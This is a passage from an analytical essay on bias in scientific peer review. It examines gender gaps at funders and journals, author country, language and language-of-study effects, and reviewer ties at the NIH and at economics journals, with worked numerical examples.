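They conclude that reviewers assessed women less favourably as scientists and that the quality of the women's science wasn't the reason. But they had no data on applicants' publications. Men publish more on average, and the Foundation programme asked reviewers to reward productivity, so reviewers who followed the instructions would have favoured men if the men had longer publication lists. Women might have shorter lists because of earlier unfair decisions. The gap would then be a disparity in Traag and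 Waltman's sense, but the Foundation reviewers would not have been biased.

Applicants also had some choice of programme, so a similar pattern would appear if the strongest women preferred the Project programme and the strongest men preferred the Foundation programme. The rules limited this choice for established researchers, who could apply to the Foundation programme only if they had a grant about to end.

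After these results, the agency trained reviewers on unconscious bias. It also guaranteed that, if the training didn't work, women would still pass the first stage in proportion to their share of applicants. Men and women then succeeded at equal rates, but the guarantee alone could have produced much of this, so the equal rates are not good evidence that the training changed reviewers' minds.

Other studies have also found larger gender gaps in how reviewers judge researchers than in how they judge the proposed research. Witteman and colleagues cite Dutch research in which reviewers scored men's and women's proposals equally but gave women lower scores as researchers. In Sweden, the gap was also largest for competence, although women scored lower for their methods as well.

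### Opposite results from two sets of journals

If women lose most when reviewers judge the person, gaps should be smaller at journals, where reviewers mainly assess the work. *Peer review and gender bias* (Squazzoni, Bravo and colleagues, 2021) used records from 145 journals, covering nearly 350,000 papers (Akst, *No Gender Bias in Peer Review*), about 1.7 million authors and 740,000 referees. Women submitted fewer papers than men, but Squazzoni and colleagues found that referees and editors treated papers by women, alone or with co-authors, somewhat more favourably.

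The pattern varied by field. In an earlier version, *No evidence of any systematic bias against manuscripts by women* (2020), women did especially well at biomedical and health journals and less well in the social sciences and humanities. *Peer review process unlikely to be primary cause* (2021), an analysis of the published version, reports that authors' gender didn't affect acceptance in the life and social sciences, but that papers with many female authors did better in biomedicine, health and the physical sciences.

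According to the same analysis, Squazzoni and colleagues didn't try to measure the quality of the papers. Suppose a journal accepts 30 per cent of papers from each sex, but women's submissions are better on average by a fifth of a standard deviation because women are more selective about what they send. If the journal judged quality accurately and applied the men's standard to everyone, it would accept about 37 per cent of the women's papers, so the equal acceptance rates would hide a penalty of 7 percentage points. If women's submissions were weaker on average, equal rates would hide an advantage for women.

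A month before this study appeared, Hagan, Topçuoğlu and colleagues (2020) had reported the opposite for journals of the American Society for Microbiology in *Women Are Underrepresented and Receive Differential Outcomes at ASM Journals*. They started with 108,706 submission records from 2012 to 2018. After linking the many resubmissions together and removing items that weren't primary research, they had 79,189 manuscripts.

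Journals rejected papers 6.7 percentage points more often when the corresponding author was a woman and 6.0 points more often when the last author was. (In microbiology, the last author usually leads the research group.) There was almost no difference for middle authors. The gaps were smaller among corresponding authors in the United States, as this table shows in percentage points:

| Papers with a woman as corresponding author were | All countries | United States |
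|---|---|---|
| Desk-rejected more often by | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Rejected after the first review more often by | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Sent back for revision less often by | 5.6 | 4.2 |

Women made up a larger share of authors outside the United States, and the journals were more likely to reject papers from abroad without review. This could explain over half of the gap in desk rejections, but only about a fifth of the gap in rejections after review. Editors and reviewers of both sexes were harder on papers by women, so recruiting more female reviewers might not close the gap.

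Hagan and colleagues also had no measure of quality, and their comparisons didn't hold authors' seniority fixed. The comparisons left out about a third of corresponding authors because their gender could not be inferred, and journals rejected these authors' papers more often than others. Some of the largest gaps are unreliable. In one category of drug research, men had an advantage of 30 points at desk rejection and 40 points after review, but the category had only 44 submissions, about 19 of them by women. With 55 categories, a few such gaps could easily arise by chance.

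### Why the two journal studies differ

The disagreement continued in the magazine The Scientist. Hagan, in *Peer Review Study Compromises Response to Gender Bias*, argued that Squazzoni's team had not accounted for several factors. Squazzoni, in *Despite Limitations, Study Offers Clues to Gender Bias*, replied that researchers face serious obstacles to running experiments across many journals that would test for causes directly.

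Part of the difference may come from whose gender the researchers counted. At the microbiology journals, the gap depended on the gender of the corresponding and last authors, and a paper with many female authors can still have a man in those positions. In Hagan and colleagues' data, 69 per cent of papers with mostly female authors had a woman as corresponding author, compared with about 26 per cent of other papers. If only the corresponding author's gender affected rejection, comparing these two groups would show a gap of less than 3 percentage points instead of 6.7.

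This can shrink a penalty but can't turn it into the advantage that Squazzoni and colleagues found. Microbiology may differ from most of the fields in their 145 journals. Hagan and colleagues mention earlier studies in which women's papers did better than men's at the American Geophysical Union's journals and worse in physics, chemistry and ecology.

*Gender differences in peer review outcomes and manuscript impact at six journals* (Fox and Paine, 2019) followed more than 23,000 manuscripts in ecology. Editors sent papers by male and female first authors to review equally often, but the women's papers received slightly worse scores and were more likely to be rejected. Fox and Paine think this was partly because men and women had different roles on their teams. Reviewers' reactions to women's names may not be the main cause, since hiding authors' names in the later trial at *Functional Ecology*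 left the gender difference unchanged.

### What longer review times can show

Even if journals accept men's and women's papers equally often, they could make women work harder for acceptance. Alvarez-Ponce, Batz and Ramirez Torres (2026), in *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review*, looked for signs of this in PubMed, using about 7.8 million articles with known dates of submission and acceptance. These are their median times, in days:

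| Who is female or male | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 101 | 94 | 7.4% |
| Corresponding author | 115 | 102 | 12.7% |
| Both | 118 | 103 | 14.6% |
| Every author | 99 | 90 | 10.0% |

Part of the gap arises because men and women publish in different journals. Within a typical journal, papers by women took about 5 or 6 per cent longer. Alvarez-Ponce and colleagues also ran a regression on 600,000 articles, controlling for journal, year, length, number of authors, readability and national income. Having a woman as first author added 2.75 days, and having one as corresponding author added 3.73. The total of about 6.5 days is less than half of the 15-day difference in the table.

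Alvarez-Ponce and colleagues calculate that delays of 7 to 15 days per paper would add up to 350 to 750 days over a career of 50 papers. They warn that this assumes an author never has two papers under review at once. Someone who works on other papers while waiting loses much less time.

A delay alone also doesn't show who caused it, because the time between submission and acceptance includes the weeks that authors spend revising. At the microbiology journals, papers by women took one to nine days longer to be ready for publication, but editors and reviewers had them for between one day less and four days more than papers by men. Much of the delay probably came from the authors' side. Reviewers may have asked women for more extensive changes, or women may have had less time to revise because of teaching or childcare.

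Seniority is another possible explanation. Women have entered these fields more recently and are more likely to leave, so the female authors were probably less experienced on average. Alvarez-Ponce and colleagues had no data on seniority.

A longer review may not be a harsher one. These data include only accepted papers, and some may have taken longer because a lenient editor gave a weak paper another round of revision instead of rejecting it. The gap was also absent or reversed in some fields, including biophysics and women's health, and it was no larger in journals with fewer female authors. This counts somewhat against the idea that reviewers judge women most harshly where there are few of them.

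### A higher bar in economics

Economists have found much longer delays than those in the biomedical data. Alvarez-Ponce and colleagues report that Hengel examined 4,435 articles in two leading economics journals and found that papers by women spent three to six months longer in review than comparable papers by men. Hengel also compared published abstracts with earlier drafts. Women had rewritten theirs more heavily during review and made them easier to read, which suggests that reviewers asked more of women. In the biomedical data, differences in readability were tiny and didn't explain the delays.

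Alexander and colleagues found that papers by women went through more rounds of review at 33 economics and finance journals, and that referees and authors both took longer over them. But Card and colleagues studied 15,147 submissions to four leading journals and found that authors' gender made no significant difference to how long referees and editors took.

Card and colleagues found that women's papers later received more citations than men's, as would be expected if referees or editors had held women to a higher standard. Readers were probably not favouring women, since other studies have found that women's work is generally cited less than men's. If readers undervalue women's papers, the standard may have been even higher than the citations suggest.

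But the test has trouble with authors who choose carefully what to submit. Suppose that a journal accepts every paper with a quality of at least 6. Men submit six papers, with qualities from 4 to 9, and women submit only three, with qualities of 7, 8 and 9:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted | 6 | 3 |
| Papers accepted | 4 | 3 |
| Acceptance rate | 67% | 100% |
| Average quality of accepted papers | 7.5 | 8 |

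The journal treated every paper alike, but someone could conclude from its acceptance rates that it favoured women, or from the quality of its accepted papers that it was harder on them. Ni and colleagues cite interviews suggesting that some women do submit this selectively.

Comparing papers with similar referee ratings reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because noisy ratings don't capture all of the difference in quality between two groups, as with prolific economists. So the citations are evidence of a higher bar only to the extent that men's and women's submissions were equally good.

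### Race and the choice of topic

Witteman and colleagues cite Ginther and colleagues' *Race, ethnicity, and NIH research awards* (2011) as part of the research linking race and ethnicity to unequal funding. They couldn't study that link themselves because the Canadian agency hadn't collected complete data on applicants' race, ethnicity, Indigeneity or disability. The large journal studies inferred gender from first names, which doesn't establish an author's race.

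Equal work is also hard to find when comparing researchers by race, and differences in the topics they choose make it harder. Hagan and colleagues cite Black women in philosophy and physics who have described how their fields devalue nontraditional subjects. They also cite a finding that NIH proposals about women's reproductive health were the least likely to win funding.

In a hypothetical example, a funder supports 10 per cent of proposals on one topic and 20 per cent on another, regardless of who writes them. If 60 per cent of minority applicants and 30 per cent of other applicants work on the first topic, and the rest work on the second, then 14 per cent of minority applicants and 17 per cent of the others will succeed. The gap disappears when a researcher controls for topic.

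If one group's proposals do worse because more of them are on a topic that does badly, reviewers may still be biased. The topic may do badly because its proposals are weaker or because the funder set aside less money for it. Reviewers may also undervalue the topic because few of them work on it or because they associate it with a group they respect less. Controlling for topic would hide this bias. An audit that changes only the name on a proposal would also miss it, because the topic stays the same.

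Hagan and colleagues looked for a related pattern among women in microbiology, across 55 research categories at five journals. They found no significant relationship between a category's share of women authors and either its number of submissions or its acceptance rate. Women were still more likely to be rejected within most categories, so topic choice doesn't seem to explain the gap at these journals.

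### Which claims hold up

Some of the disagreement between studies may come more from the career stages of the researchers than from the methods used. Witteman and colleagues mention experiments in which scientists rated fictitious female students as less competent than male ones, and others in which academics preferred women for faculty jobs. They also cite research suggesting that women face discrimination early on but are favoured once they have proved themselves in a male-dominated setting. The Swedish applicants had all finished their doctorates within the previous five years, while journals receive papers from people at every stage. If bias against women early in their careers becomes bias in their favour later, a large archive could show no average effect even though reviewers treated many individuals unequally.

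The evidence doesn't support the claim that reviewers generally demand two and a half times as much from women. If they did, women's submissions would have to be far better than men's to produce the results that Squazzoni and colleagues found. But women did do worse in review at the microbiology and ecology journals, in Canada's Foundation programme and, by a smaller margin, at *Science*.

It is much less certain that women's names cause these gaps. The WSDM experiment found no significant penalty for women, but it couldn't rule out a penalty as large as the gap at the microbiology journals.

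Alvarez-Ponce and colleagues suggest giving the same manuscript to two groups of referees, one under women's names and the other under men's. Such an experiment would need about 1,600 reviews in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in favourable recommendations, assuming roughly half the reviews were favourable. Huber and colleagues had only about 100 reviews in each group, which was enough to detect the effect of an author's Nobel prize but too few to reliably detect a 5-point gap between men and women.

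## Do an author's country and language affect the verdict?

Reviewers for an American journal may mark down a Vietnamese researcher's paper because they see a Vietnamese university on the title page, because the English is awkward, or because the study took place in Vietnam. These causes need different remedies. Hiding the authors' names and affiliations keeps reviewers from seeing the university but doesn't change the English or the setting. A British researcher who studies Vietnamese hospitals may also face reviewers who are uninterested in the setting.

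Records of past decisions can show a gap, but they rarely show which of these causes produced it. Smith, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Peer review perpetuates barriers for historically excluded groups*, combined 31 studies of biology journals, covering 312,740 manuscripts. Authors did worse if they worked in Asia, in a country where English is not the main language, or in a country with a low human development index. When the researchers put continent, language and development into one model, each still predicted journals' overall decisions, but none predicted reviewers' scores. Editors may therefore be responsible for more of the gap than reviewers. But few of the studies recorded where authors worked, so the analysis of scores could easily have missed an effect. These comparisons also don't control for the papers' quality.

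### The country on the title page

The American Heart Association's annual research meeting receives about 13,500 abstracts a year. Its reviewers saw authors' names and institutions in 2000 and 2001, but not from 2002 to 2004. Ross and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance*, compared the acceptance rates, in per cent:

| Abstracts from | Names shown | Names hidden |
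|---|---|---|
| The United States | 40.8 | 33.4 |
| All other countries | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Other English-speaking countries | 31.1 | 28.8 |
| Non-English-speaking countries | 20.9 | 22.8 |

The gap between American and foreign abstracts fell from 18.2 points to 9.7 when reviewers could no longer see the authors' names. Outside the United States, the gap between English-speaking countries and the rest fell from 10.2 points to 6.0. Reviewers saw the authors' English in both periods, so the reduction probably came from hiding information on the title page rather than from the prose. The remaining gap could reflect awkward English, weaker research, or reviewers guessing where an abstract came from.

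Everyone's names disappeared at once, so a change in who submitted abstracts after 2001 could explain some of the difference.

Harris and colleagues (2017) ran a randomised experiment in which clinicians in England rated the same four published abstracts twice, four weeks apart. Between rounds, the researchers switched the authors' supposed institutions between rich and poor countries without telling the clinicians. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, the rich-country institutions included Harvard and Freiburg, and the poor-country ones included the University of Addis Ababa in Ethiopia and Mzuzu University in Malawi. Of the 551 clinicians who completed the first round, 347 completed the second.

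*The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* (Skopec, Issa and colleagues, 2020), a review that Harris co-wrote, reports the results on scales from 0 to 100. A rich-country source raised the clinicians' ratings of an abstract's relevance by 4.5 points and their willingness to recommend it to a colleague by 3.1. It raised their ratings of the strength of the evidence by only 1.4 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to 2.8.

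These effects are small, and the clearest one isn't necessarily a mistake. One abstract was about HIV services for mothers and children. A clinician who saw a Malawian university on it might assume the study took place in Malawi and reasonably conclude that its findings applied less to patients in England. The experiment may therefore have changed the apparent setting of the research as well as its authors' country. It also changed the university's prestige, since Harvard is more prestigious than Mzuzu.

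Harris and colleagues had already run a similar four-abstract survey of 899 public health professors in the United States. Nielsen and colleagues report that the professors were more willing to recommend one abstract when its source was in a rich country, but the results for the other three were inconclusive, and the ratings of the evidence showed no country bias. Nielsen and colleagues' own survey, across six fields, also found almost no difference in scores. If reviewers hold a general prejudice against poorer countries, it seems to have little effect on how they rate the science in a short abstract.

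### Reviewers who favour their compatriots

Reviewers might prefer work from their own country even if they have no view about rich and poor countries. In *US and Non-US Submissions*, Link (1998) looked for this preference in two years of submissions to *Gastroenterology*. American and foreign reviewers judged foreign papers almost identically. Both groups ranked American papers above foreign ones, but foreign reviewers favored them only slightly, while American reviewers favored them much more.

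If American papers were better, both groups should have preferred them to the same extent. But the two groups may have read different American papers, and editors may have sent the stronger ones to American specialists.

Dumlao and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Geographical diversity of peer reviewers shapes author success*, compared reviewers of the same manuscript, using 204,718 submissions to 60 science and engineering journals from the Institute of Physics Publishing. A reviewer from the corresponding author's country was 4.78 percentage points more likely to give a positive review, meaning any recommendation except rejection.

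Some reviewers are lenient with everybody. At the journals studied in *Gender and geographical bias in the editorial decision-making process of biomedical journals*, reviewers in high-income countries made 94.7 per cent of the recommendations to reject but only 88.6 per cent of those to accept. Reviewers in poorer countries may be more lenient, or they may receive different papers. Dumlao and Teplitskiy's comparison therefore also adjusted for how generous each reviewer usually was, according to an abstract of the study, *Geographical Representation of Author Country Among Peer Reviewers and Publishing Success*. The preference appeared among authors from rich, middle-income and poor countries alike.

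If everyone favours compatriots equally, it might seem that the favours should cancel out. They don't, because some countries supply far more reviewers than others. Suppose that all papers are equally good, and that reviewers everywhere approve 55 per cent of papers from their own country and 50 per cent of papers from abroad. A journal picks two reviewers at random and accepts a paper only if both approve it:

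| Author's country supplies | Chance that a reviewer approves | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of reviewers | 52.0% | 27.0% |
| 10% of reviewers | 50.5% | 25.5% |
| No reviewers | 50.0% | 25.0% |

In the example, authors in the largest country end up with 8 per cent more acceptances than authors in a country with no reviewers, although all reviewers are equally biased. If every country supplied the same share of reviewers, the advantage would disappear even though each reviewer still favoured compatriots.

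In the real data, reviewers came from the author's own country about 30 per cent of the time for American authors, 27 per cent for Chinese authors and 14 per cent for Indian authors. These rates are eight or nine times those for less-represented countries with similar incomes. Multiplying the 4.78-point preference by the difference in access to same-country reviewers gives American authors an advantage of roughly 1.3 percentage points per review over authors in a comparably rich country with few reviewers.

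By the same calculation, authors in rich countries have very little advantage over those in poor ones. Authors in high-income countries had a reviewer from their own country 5.0 per cent of the time and those in poorer countries 2.7 per cent, a difference that amounts to about a tenth of a percentage point per review. Having reviewers from the same country mainly helps authors from countries that produce a lot of science, including China and India. It therefore probably doesn't explain the penalty that Zhang and colleagues found for Chinese authors at *Science*, unless few of that journal's reviewers work in China.

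The computer science conference WSDM was too small to show whether reviewers who see authors' names favour papers from their own country. Skopec and colleagues report that reviewers who saw names had 1.15 times the odds of favouring such a paper, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.86. That range includes no effect, but it also includes a rise from 50 to 55 per cent, which is an odds ratio of about 1.2.

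### Why compatriots give higher scores

Dumlao and Teplitskiy have changed their account of how hiding authors' names affects reviewers' preference for compatriots. In their 2024 preprint, *Lack of Peer Reviewer Diversity Advantages Authors from Wealthier Countries*, they reported that anonymity reduced the preference to a level that was no longer statistically significant. In the published paper, they report that anonymity did not significantly reduce it. They put the reduction at 0.67 points (P = 0.07) in a poster. By a rough calculation, the data fit anything from no reduction to a reduction of about 1.4 points, so most of the 4.78-point preference would remain.

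Perhaps reviewers recognise their compatriots' work even when it carries no name. But they may also be responding to something in the paper, such as a topic or style of argument that is common in their country. In that case, the preference has little to do with nationality itself.

Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub (2026), in *Homophily in grant evaluations*, tested this explanation on 37,073 applications to the European Research Council. They too compared reviewers of the same proposal and adjusted for how generously each reviewer usually scores. On a five-point scale, reviewers who shared both the applicant's citizenship and country of work scored the project 0.16 points higher at the first stage, about a sixth of a standard deviation. The difference was 0.08 points for sharing only citizenship, 0.06 for sharing only the country of work, and 0.02 for sharing the applicant's gender.

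The researchers then adjusted for how closely the proposal resembled the reviewer's own papers, whether the reviewer and applicant shared co-authors, and whether the reviewer usually handled the topic. The preference for compatriots hardly changed, so shared scientific tastes probably don't explain it.

Reviewers might instead know more about a compatriot's record or laboratory. That knowledge should help them recognise both weak and strong applicants, so they should give compatriots more very low scores as well as more very high ones. Reviewers who shared both citizenship and country with an applicant gave the top score 1.0 percentage point more often, against a usual rate of 4.7 per cent, but gave the bottom score slightly less often. This is evidence against the explanation, though not decisive, because people may hear more about their compatriots' successes than their failures.

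Grant reviewers see every applicant's name, so we can't tell from these results what would happen under anonymity. At *Functional Ecology*, anonymity removed most of the advantage of authors in richer countries, but that could have happened even if reviewers still favoured work similar to that of their compatriots.

### When the English is awkward

In the *Functional Ecology* trial, hiding authors' names closed most of the gap between countries with high and low English proficiency, although it didn't change the writing. Among papers that editors sent out for review, awkward English therefore can't have hurt authors from low-proficiency countries much on average. Editors may have already rejected the worst-written papers.

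Reviewers in machine learning seem to complain more about some authors' writing than others'. *"You cannot sound like GPT"* (Lepp and Smith, 2025) examined reviews from the conference ICLR. According to *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026), the study found that reviewers were critical of the writing style of authors at institutions in countries where English is less widely spoken. Those authors may have written less clearly, and a complaint about style doesn't show that the reviewer lowered the score.

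The usual defence of such complaints is that clear writing is part of a paper's quality. This is right when the reader can't tell what the authors did. If a methods section doesn't say clearly whether patients took a drug before or after a test, nobody can check or repeat the study, whether the cause was poor English or poor thinking. Reviewers can also fairly lower a mark for presentation when a paper takes twice as long to read as it should.

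Awkward English shouldn't lower a paper's marks for methods or novelty when the meaning is clear, because it doesn't change the sample size or the originality of the idea. An experiment can test whether it does by giving some reviewers a study in polished English and others the same study in awkward English, then asking for separate marks for clarity, methods and novelty. A lower clarity mark for the awkward version would be accurate, but a lower methods mark would be a bias, as long as reviewers of both versions could correctly describe what the researchers had done.

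Error-filled English can be a sign of careless research, but it may be a weaker sign when the author is writing in a second language. Suppose that a fifth of authors in each group do careless research. Suppose also that 40 per cent of careless native speakers and 10 per cent of careful ones write error-filled English, compared with 70 per cent of careless second-language authors and 60 per cent of careful ones. When a native speaker's paper is full of errors, the chance that the research is careless rises from 20 to 50 per cent. For a second-language author, it rises only to 23 per cent.

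Double-blind review can make reviewers more likely to mistake a second-language writer's errors for a native speaker's carelessness, because they may not know that the author is writing in a second language. Language models that correct grammar make tidy prose a weaker sign of care for all authors, since a careless author can now produce it in minutes.

Even a fair complaint about grammar usually justifies a revision rather than a rejection, because an editor can have the language corrected after acceptance. But when Smith and colleagues checked the websites of 541 ecology and evolution journals, they found that only 1.1 per cent offered free language editing, and many told authors to get outside help.

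### Research about other languages

Natural language processing is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Barkhordar and colleagues say its reviewers show language-of-study bias when they judge a paper by the language it studies instead of its scientific merit. In one of their examples, a reviewer wanted a paper about Korean to test its method on Japanese too, although the paper made no claims about other languages.

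Specialists labelled 529 extracts from reviews, with access to the full papers. Barkhordar and colleagues then used the language model that best matched these labels, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to search 15,645 reviews from six sets of conference papers:

| Papers about | Reviews | Reviews with a biased remark |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 12,125 | 0.4% |
| One other language | 676 | 14.8% |
| Several named languages | 1,913 | 4.2% |

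Among reviews of papers about one language other than English, 71 contained an unfair criticism and 31 contained unearned praise, for instance for simply working on a neglected language. The most common complaint, in 62 per cent of the extracts that the specialists judged negative, was that the work might not apply to other languages. Reviewers also dismissed the work's impact, asked why anyone would choose that language, or treated English as the standard for a convincing result.

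The roughly 40-fold difference between English and other languages comes partly from how bias was defined. A demand for more languages counted as biased only if the paper had limited its claims to particular ones. Papers that test a method on English often don't mention the language, so the same demand counts as fair criticism of them. Suppose that reviewers ask for more languages in 15 per cent of reviews, whichever language a paper studies, and that every paper about another language limits its claims to that language but only 5 per cent of papers about English do. Reviews would then count as biased 15 per cent of the time for other languages and 0.75 per cent of the time for English, a 20-fold difference.

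There is still a double standard, but some of it lies in what authors feel they must say. Someone studying Korean has to name the language and justify choosing it, while someone studying English can present the result as a finding about language in general. A consistent reviewer would ask both authors whether their evidence supports their claims.

Barkhordar and colleagues counted remarks rather than scores, so they can't tell how many papers were rejected because of the language studied. Most of the public reviews were of accepted papers, so if unfair remarks helped get other papers rejected, the real rate of such remarks is higher.

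Authors often study the languages spoken around them, so a bias against a language can look like a bias against a country. A conference that hid every author's name would still reject more papers from Korea if its reviewers undervalued work on Korean.

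## Do reviewers' ties and rivalries with authors distort their scores?

Reviewers often have closer ties to an author than a shared country. They may have trained in the same department or built their own research on the author's findings, which could make them too generous. Or they may have submitted a rival paper to the same conference, which could make them too harsh. But people with close ties to a piece of work often understand it best, so a journal or funder that excludes them to reduce bias also loses their knowledge.

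### Friends and schools of thought

Cronyism usually means favouring friends, former students or colleagues. Sociologists who observed the grant committees of Britain's Science and Engineering Research Council thought it mattered more that reviewers favour people from their own school of thought, whether or not they have met. They called this cognitive particularism, and it is also known as cognitive cronyism. A neuroscientist who studies memory with brain scans might rate a stranger's scanning project above a friend's behavioural experiment, because scanning seems the obvious way to study memory.

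Favouritism between friends mainly affects which individuals get funded. Cognitive cronyism, where reviewers favour work from their own school of thought, can shift a whole field's funding towards one school's methods if most of a committee belongs to that school.

Reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at the journal *PLOS ONE* fit this account. Reviewers gave higher scores to manuscripts by authors closer to them in the network of co-authors, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. Scores rose by about 0.11 points, on a scale from 1 to 4, with each step closer. The journal tells reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid, so their opinions about which topics matter should have had little influence.

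Friendship can't easily explain the whole pattern, because distant reviewers also scored papers more favorably than very distant ones, and neither group had much to gain from helping the author. Excluding an author's friends from reviewing would therefore leave much of the difference. But very distant reviewers may know a paper's methods less well and be slower to trust them, which would produce a similar pattern without any loyalty to a school of thought.

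If reviewers favour their own school of thought, authors have a reason to join the largest one. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations* describes researchers as choosing between safe assumptions, which usually lead to publishable papers, and risky ones, which occasionally lead to a major advance. Its argument partly relies on the conjecture that reviewers support papers that share their assumptions. An early-career researcher who needs publications soon might then choose the safe assumptions even when the risky ones seem more promising.

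### How Li measured ties at the NIH

A reviewer who favours work close to their own might be biased, or might correctly see merits that others miss. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Danielle Li (2013) tried to separate these explanations using 93,558 applications to the NIH for R01 grants between 1992 and 2005. These grants are the main source of money for most academic biomedical laboratories in the United States.

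Li counted an applicant as tied to a panel member if that member had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. This measures intellectual proximity more than friendship, since NIH rules stop co-authors, colleagues and former advisers from taking part in the review. It is also harder for applicants to manipulate than a count of their own citations to reviewers, because they choose whom they cite.

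Good scientists attract more citations, including from panel members, so an applicant with four ties may do better than one with none simply because they are a better scientist.

Li dealt with this by using the panels' mix of permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who join as needed. Permanent members have more influence, partly because they typically write initial assessments of eight to ten applications per meeting, while temporary members write one or two. Yet the two groups have similar scientific records, and many people serve in both roles at different times.

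She therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had ties to the same total number of members, but to different numbers of permanent ones. For example, one applicant might have a single tie to a permanent member, and another a single tie to a temporary member. If the two kinds of applicants submit equally good applications on average, a difference in their success shows the effect of having a more influential connection.

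The members' roles weren't assigned at random, since officials might call in a temporary expert because an applicant's work is unfamiliar to the permanent members. But Li found little difference in past records or later citations between applicants with ties to permanent members and those with ties to temporary ones. Li got similar results when comparing the same applicant's success at different meetings.

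### Separating favour from knowledge

Li also needed a measure of quality for applications that the NIH had rejected. R01 applicants have to present so many preliminary results that they often publish the proposed work even without the grant. So she searched for papers that each applicant published on the same topic within a year of the panel's meeting, and counted their later citations. A grant is unlikely to have paid for research published that soon.

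To check this, she compared funded and unfunded applications with the same score, which exist because the NIH's institutes have different budgets. The two groups had similar citations later, so the grant itself didn't seem to be raising the measure.

In simplified form, Li then estimated:

chance of funding = a + b × ties + c × quality + d × ties × quality + controls

Here, "ties" means connections to permanent members. If *b* is positive, applicants with ties do better than equally good applicants without ties, which Li treats as bias. If *d* is positive, the panel's decisions depend more on quality when a permanent member knows the applicant's work, which suggests better information.

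Li found that, without any adjustment, each additional permanent member with a tie to an applicant was associated with a 3.3-point increase in the chance of funding, from an average of 21.4 per cent. Adjusting for applicants' records reduced the increase to 1.5 points. Holding the total number of ties fixed as well reduced it to about 0.7 points, or 3.1 per cent of the average chance. Most of the raw advantage therefore came from differences between applicants, but some favouritism remained. The panel's decisions were also over 50 per cent more closely related to quality when at least one permanent member had a tie to the applicant.

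The 0.7 points are the advantage of a tie to a permanent member over a tie to a temporary one. Temporary members also have some influence, so the effect of having any tie could be larger.

### Why excluding connected reviewers can make decisions worse

Suppose that 20 of the 100 applications in a field are strong and 80 are weak. This invented example compares three kinds of reviewer:

| Reviewers | Strong applications funded | Weak applications funded | Share of funded applications that are strong |
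|---|---|---|---|
| Connected and impartial | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| Connected and biased | 19 | 12 | 61% |
| Unconnected and impartial | 12 | 12 | 50% |

Bias triples the number of weak applications that the connected reviewers fund. But they still choose better than the unconnected reviewers, who fund just as many weak applications because they can't tell them from strong ones. If bias led the connected reviewers to fund all 20 strong applications and 30 weak ones, only 40 per cent of the funded applications would be strong, and it would be better to exclude those reviewers.

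Li estimates that the NIH is closer to the situation in the table. Treating applicants with ties as though they had none would remove both the favouritism and the reviewers' extra knowledge, and would lower the quality of funded research, measured by later citations and publications, by 2 to 3 per cent.

The journal version published four years later, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), is more cautious and concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. After controlling for applicants' records, one more tie to a permanent member raised the chance of funding by just under 2 percentage points among the quarter of applications with the best later citations. It made almost no difference among the weaker half. A well-informed, impartial reviewer should have made weak applications less likely to succeed, so bias may have cancelled out that effect.

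Li's measure of quality is crude, however. Only about 14 per cent of applications led to matching papers with any citations, so it does little to distinguish among the rest. If panel members valued something that citations miss, such as a technique that other laboratories need but rarely cite, their preference would also look like bias.

A system that produces a small average gain in citations could also harm people outside the favoured networks. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li warned that students from minority groups or rural institutions might avoid a field that looks like a club. Her estimate covers only grant applicants, so it can't include the research that people who never entered the field might have done.

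### Listening to a reviewer with a known bias

A panel could also keep its connected reviewers and allow for their favouritism. Li uses a mathematical model to show when their advice is still worth following. In the model, the reviewer knows more about the application than the panel does, but benefits personally if the panel funds it. The panel knows about this benefit and has only the reviewer's recommendation to go on.

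Suppose a reviewer's estimates of quality are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, and the panel wants to fund only applications above 7. If the reviewer recommends everything above 6, the recommended applications average 8, so the panel should follow the advice even though some score below 7. If the reviewer recommends everything above 3, the average is only 6.5, so the panel should ignore the recommendations. In the second case, the reviewer's favouritism hurts the excellent applicants too, because the panel can no longer tell who they are.

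### Ties to editors and referees

Ties to a journal's editor can affect a paper's chances before it reaches referees. *Clubs and Networks in Economics Reviewing* (Carrell, Figlio and Lusher, 2024) examined submissions to the *Journal of Human Resources*. Authors were more likely to avoid a desk rejection if they had attended the same doctoral programme as the editor handling their paper, had worked with the editor, or were close to the editor in the co-authorship network. Sharing a programme at the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, also helped. Doctoral and employment ties influenced referees in a similar way.

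Editors and referees also responded when they shared a sign of ability with an author, such as a degree from a highly ranked programme or an article in one of the top five economics journals. This can happen even if they don't know the author. A referee with a degree from a leading university may trust others with such degrees, or may have learned there to value the kind of economics those people do.

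An earlier version, *Clubs and Networks in Economic Reviewing* (2023), reports some evidence that published papers by authors with closer ties to editors later received fewer citations. Editors may have held those authors to a lower standard, or authors who know an editor may be more willing to submit a borderline paper.

If the citation result does reflect a lower standard, it differs from Li's finding that ties helped panels choose better, perhaps because the ties were of different kinds. A reviewer who has cited someone's research probably knows that research, while an editor who attended the same university may know the person but little about the topic. Both might show similar favouritism, but only the reviewer would bring much extra knowledge. In Sweden, a tie to a committee member raised fellowship applicants' scores even though that member didn't score them.

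In the anonymous medical competition studied by Boudreau and colleagues, however, evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. This need not conflict with Li's results. Two people who use the same keywords may belong to opposing schools, while a reviewer who cites an applicant has usually found the applicant's work useful. Some evaluators might also have scored harshly because they saw the applicants as competitors.

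### What a reviewer gains by marking down a rival

When a conference accepts a fixed number of papers, a reviewer who has also submitted one has a direct reason to give others low scores. If a low score keeps out a paper that would otherwise be accepted, it frees a place that might go to the reviewer's own paper. The reviewer doesn't gain in this way if the conference accepts every paper that meets a fixed standard.

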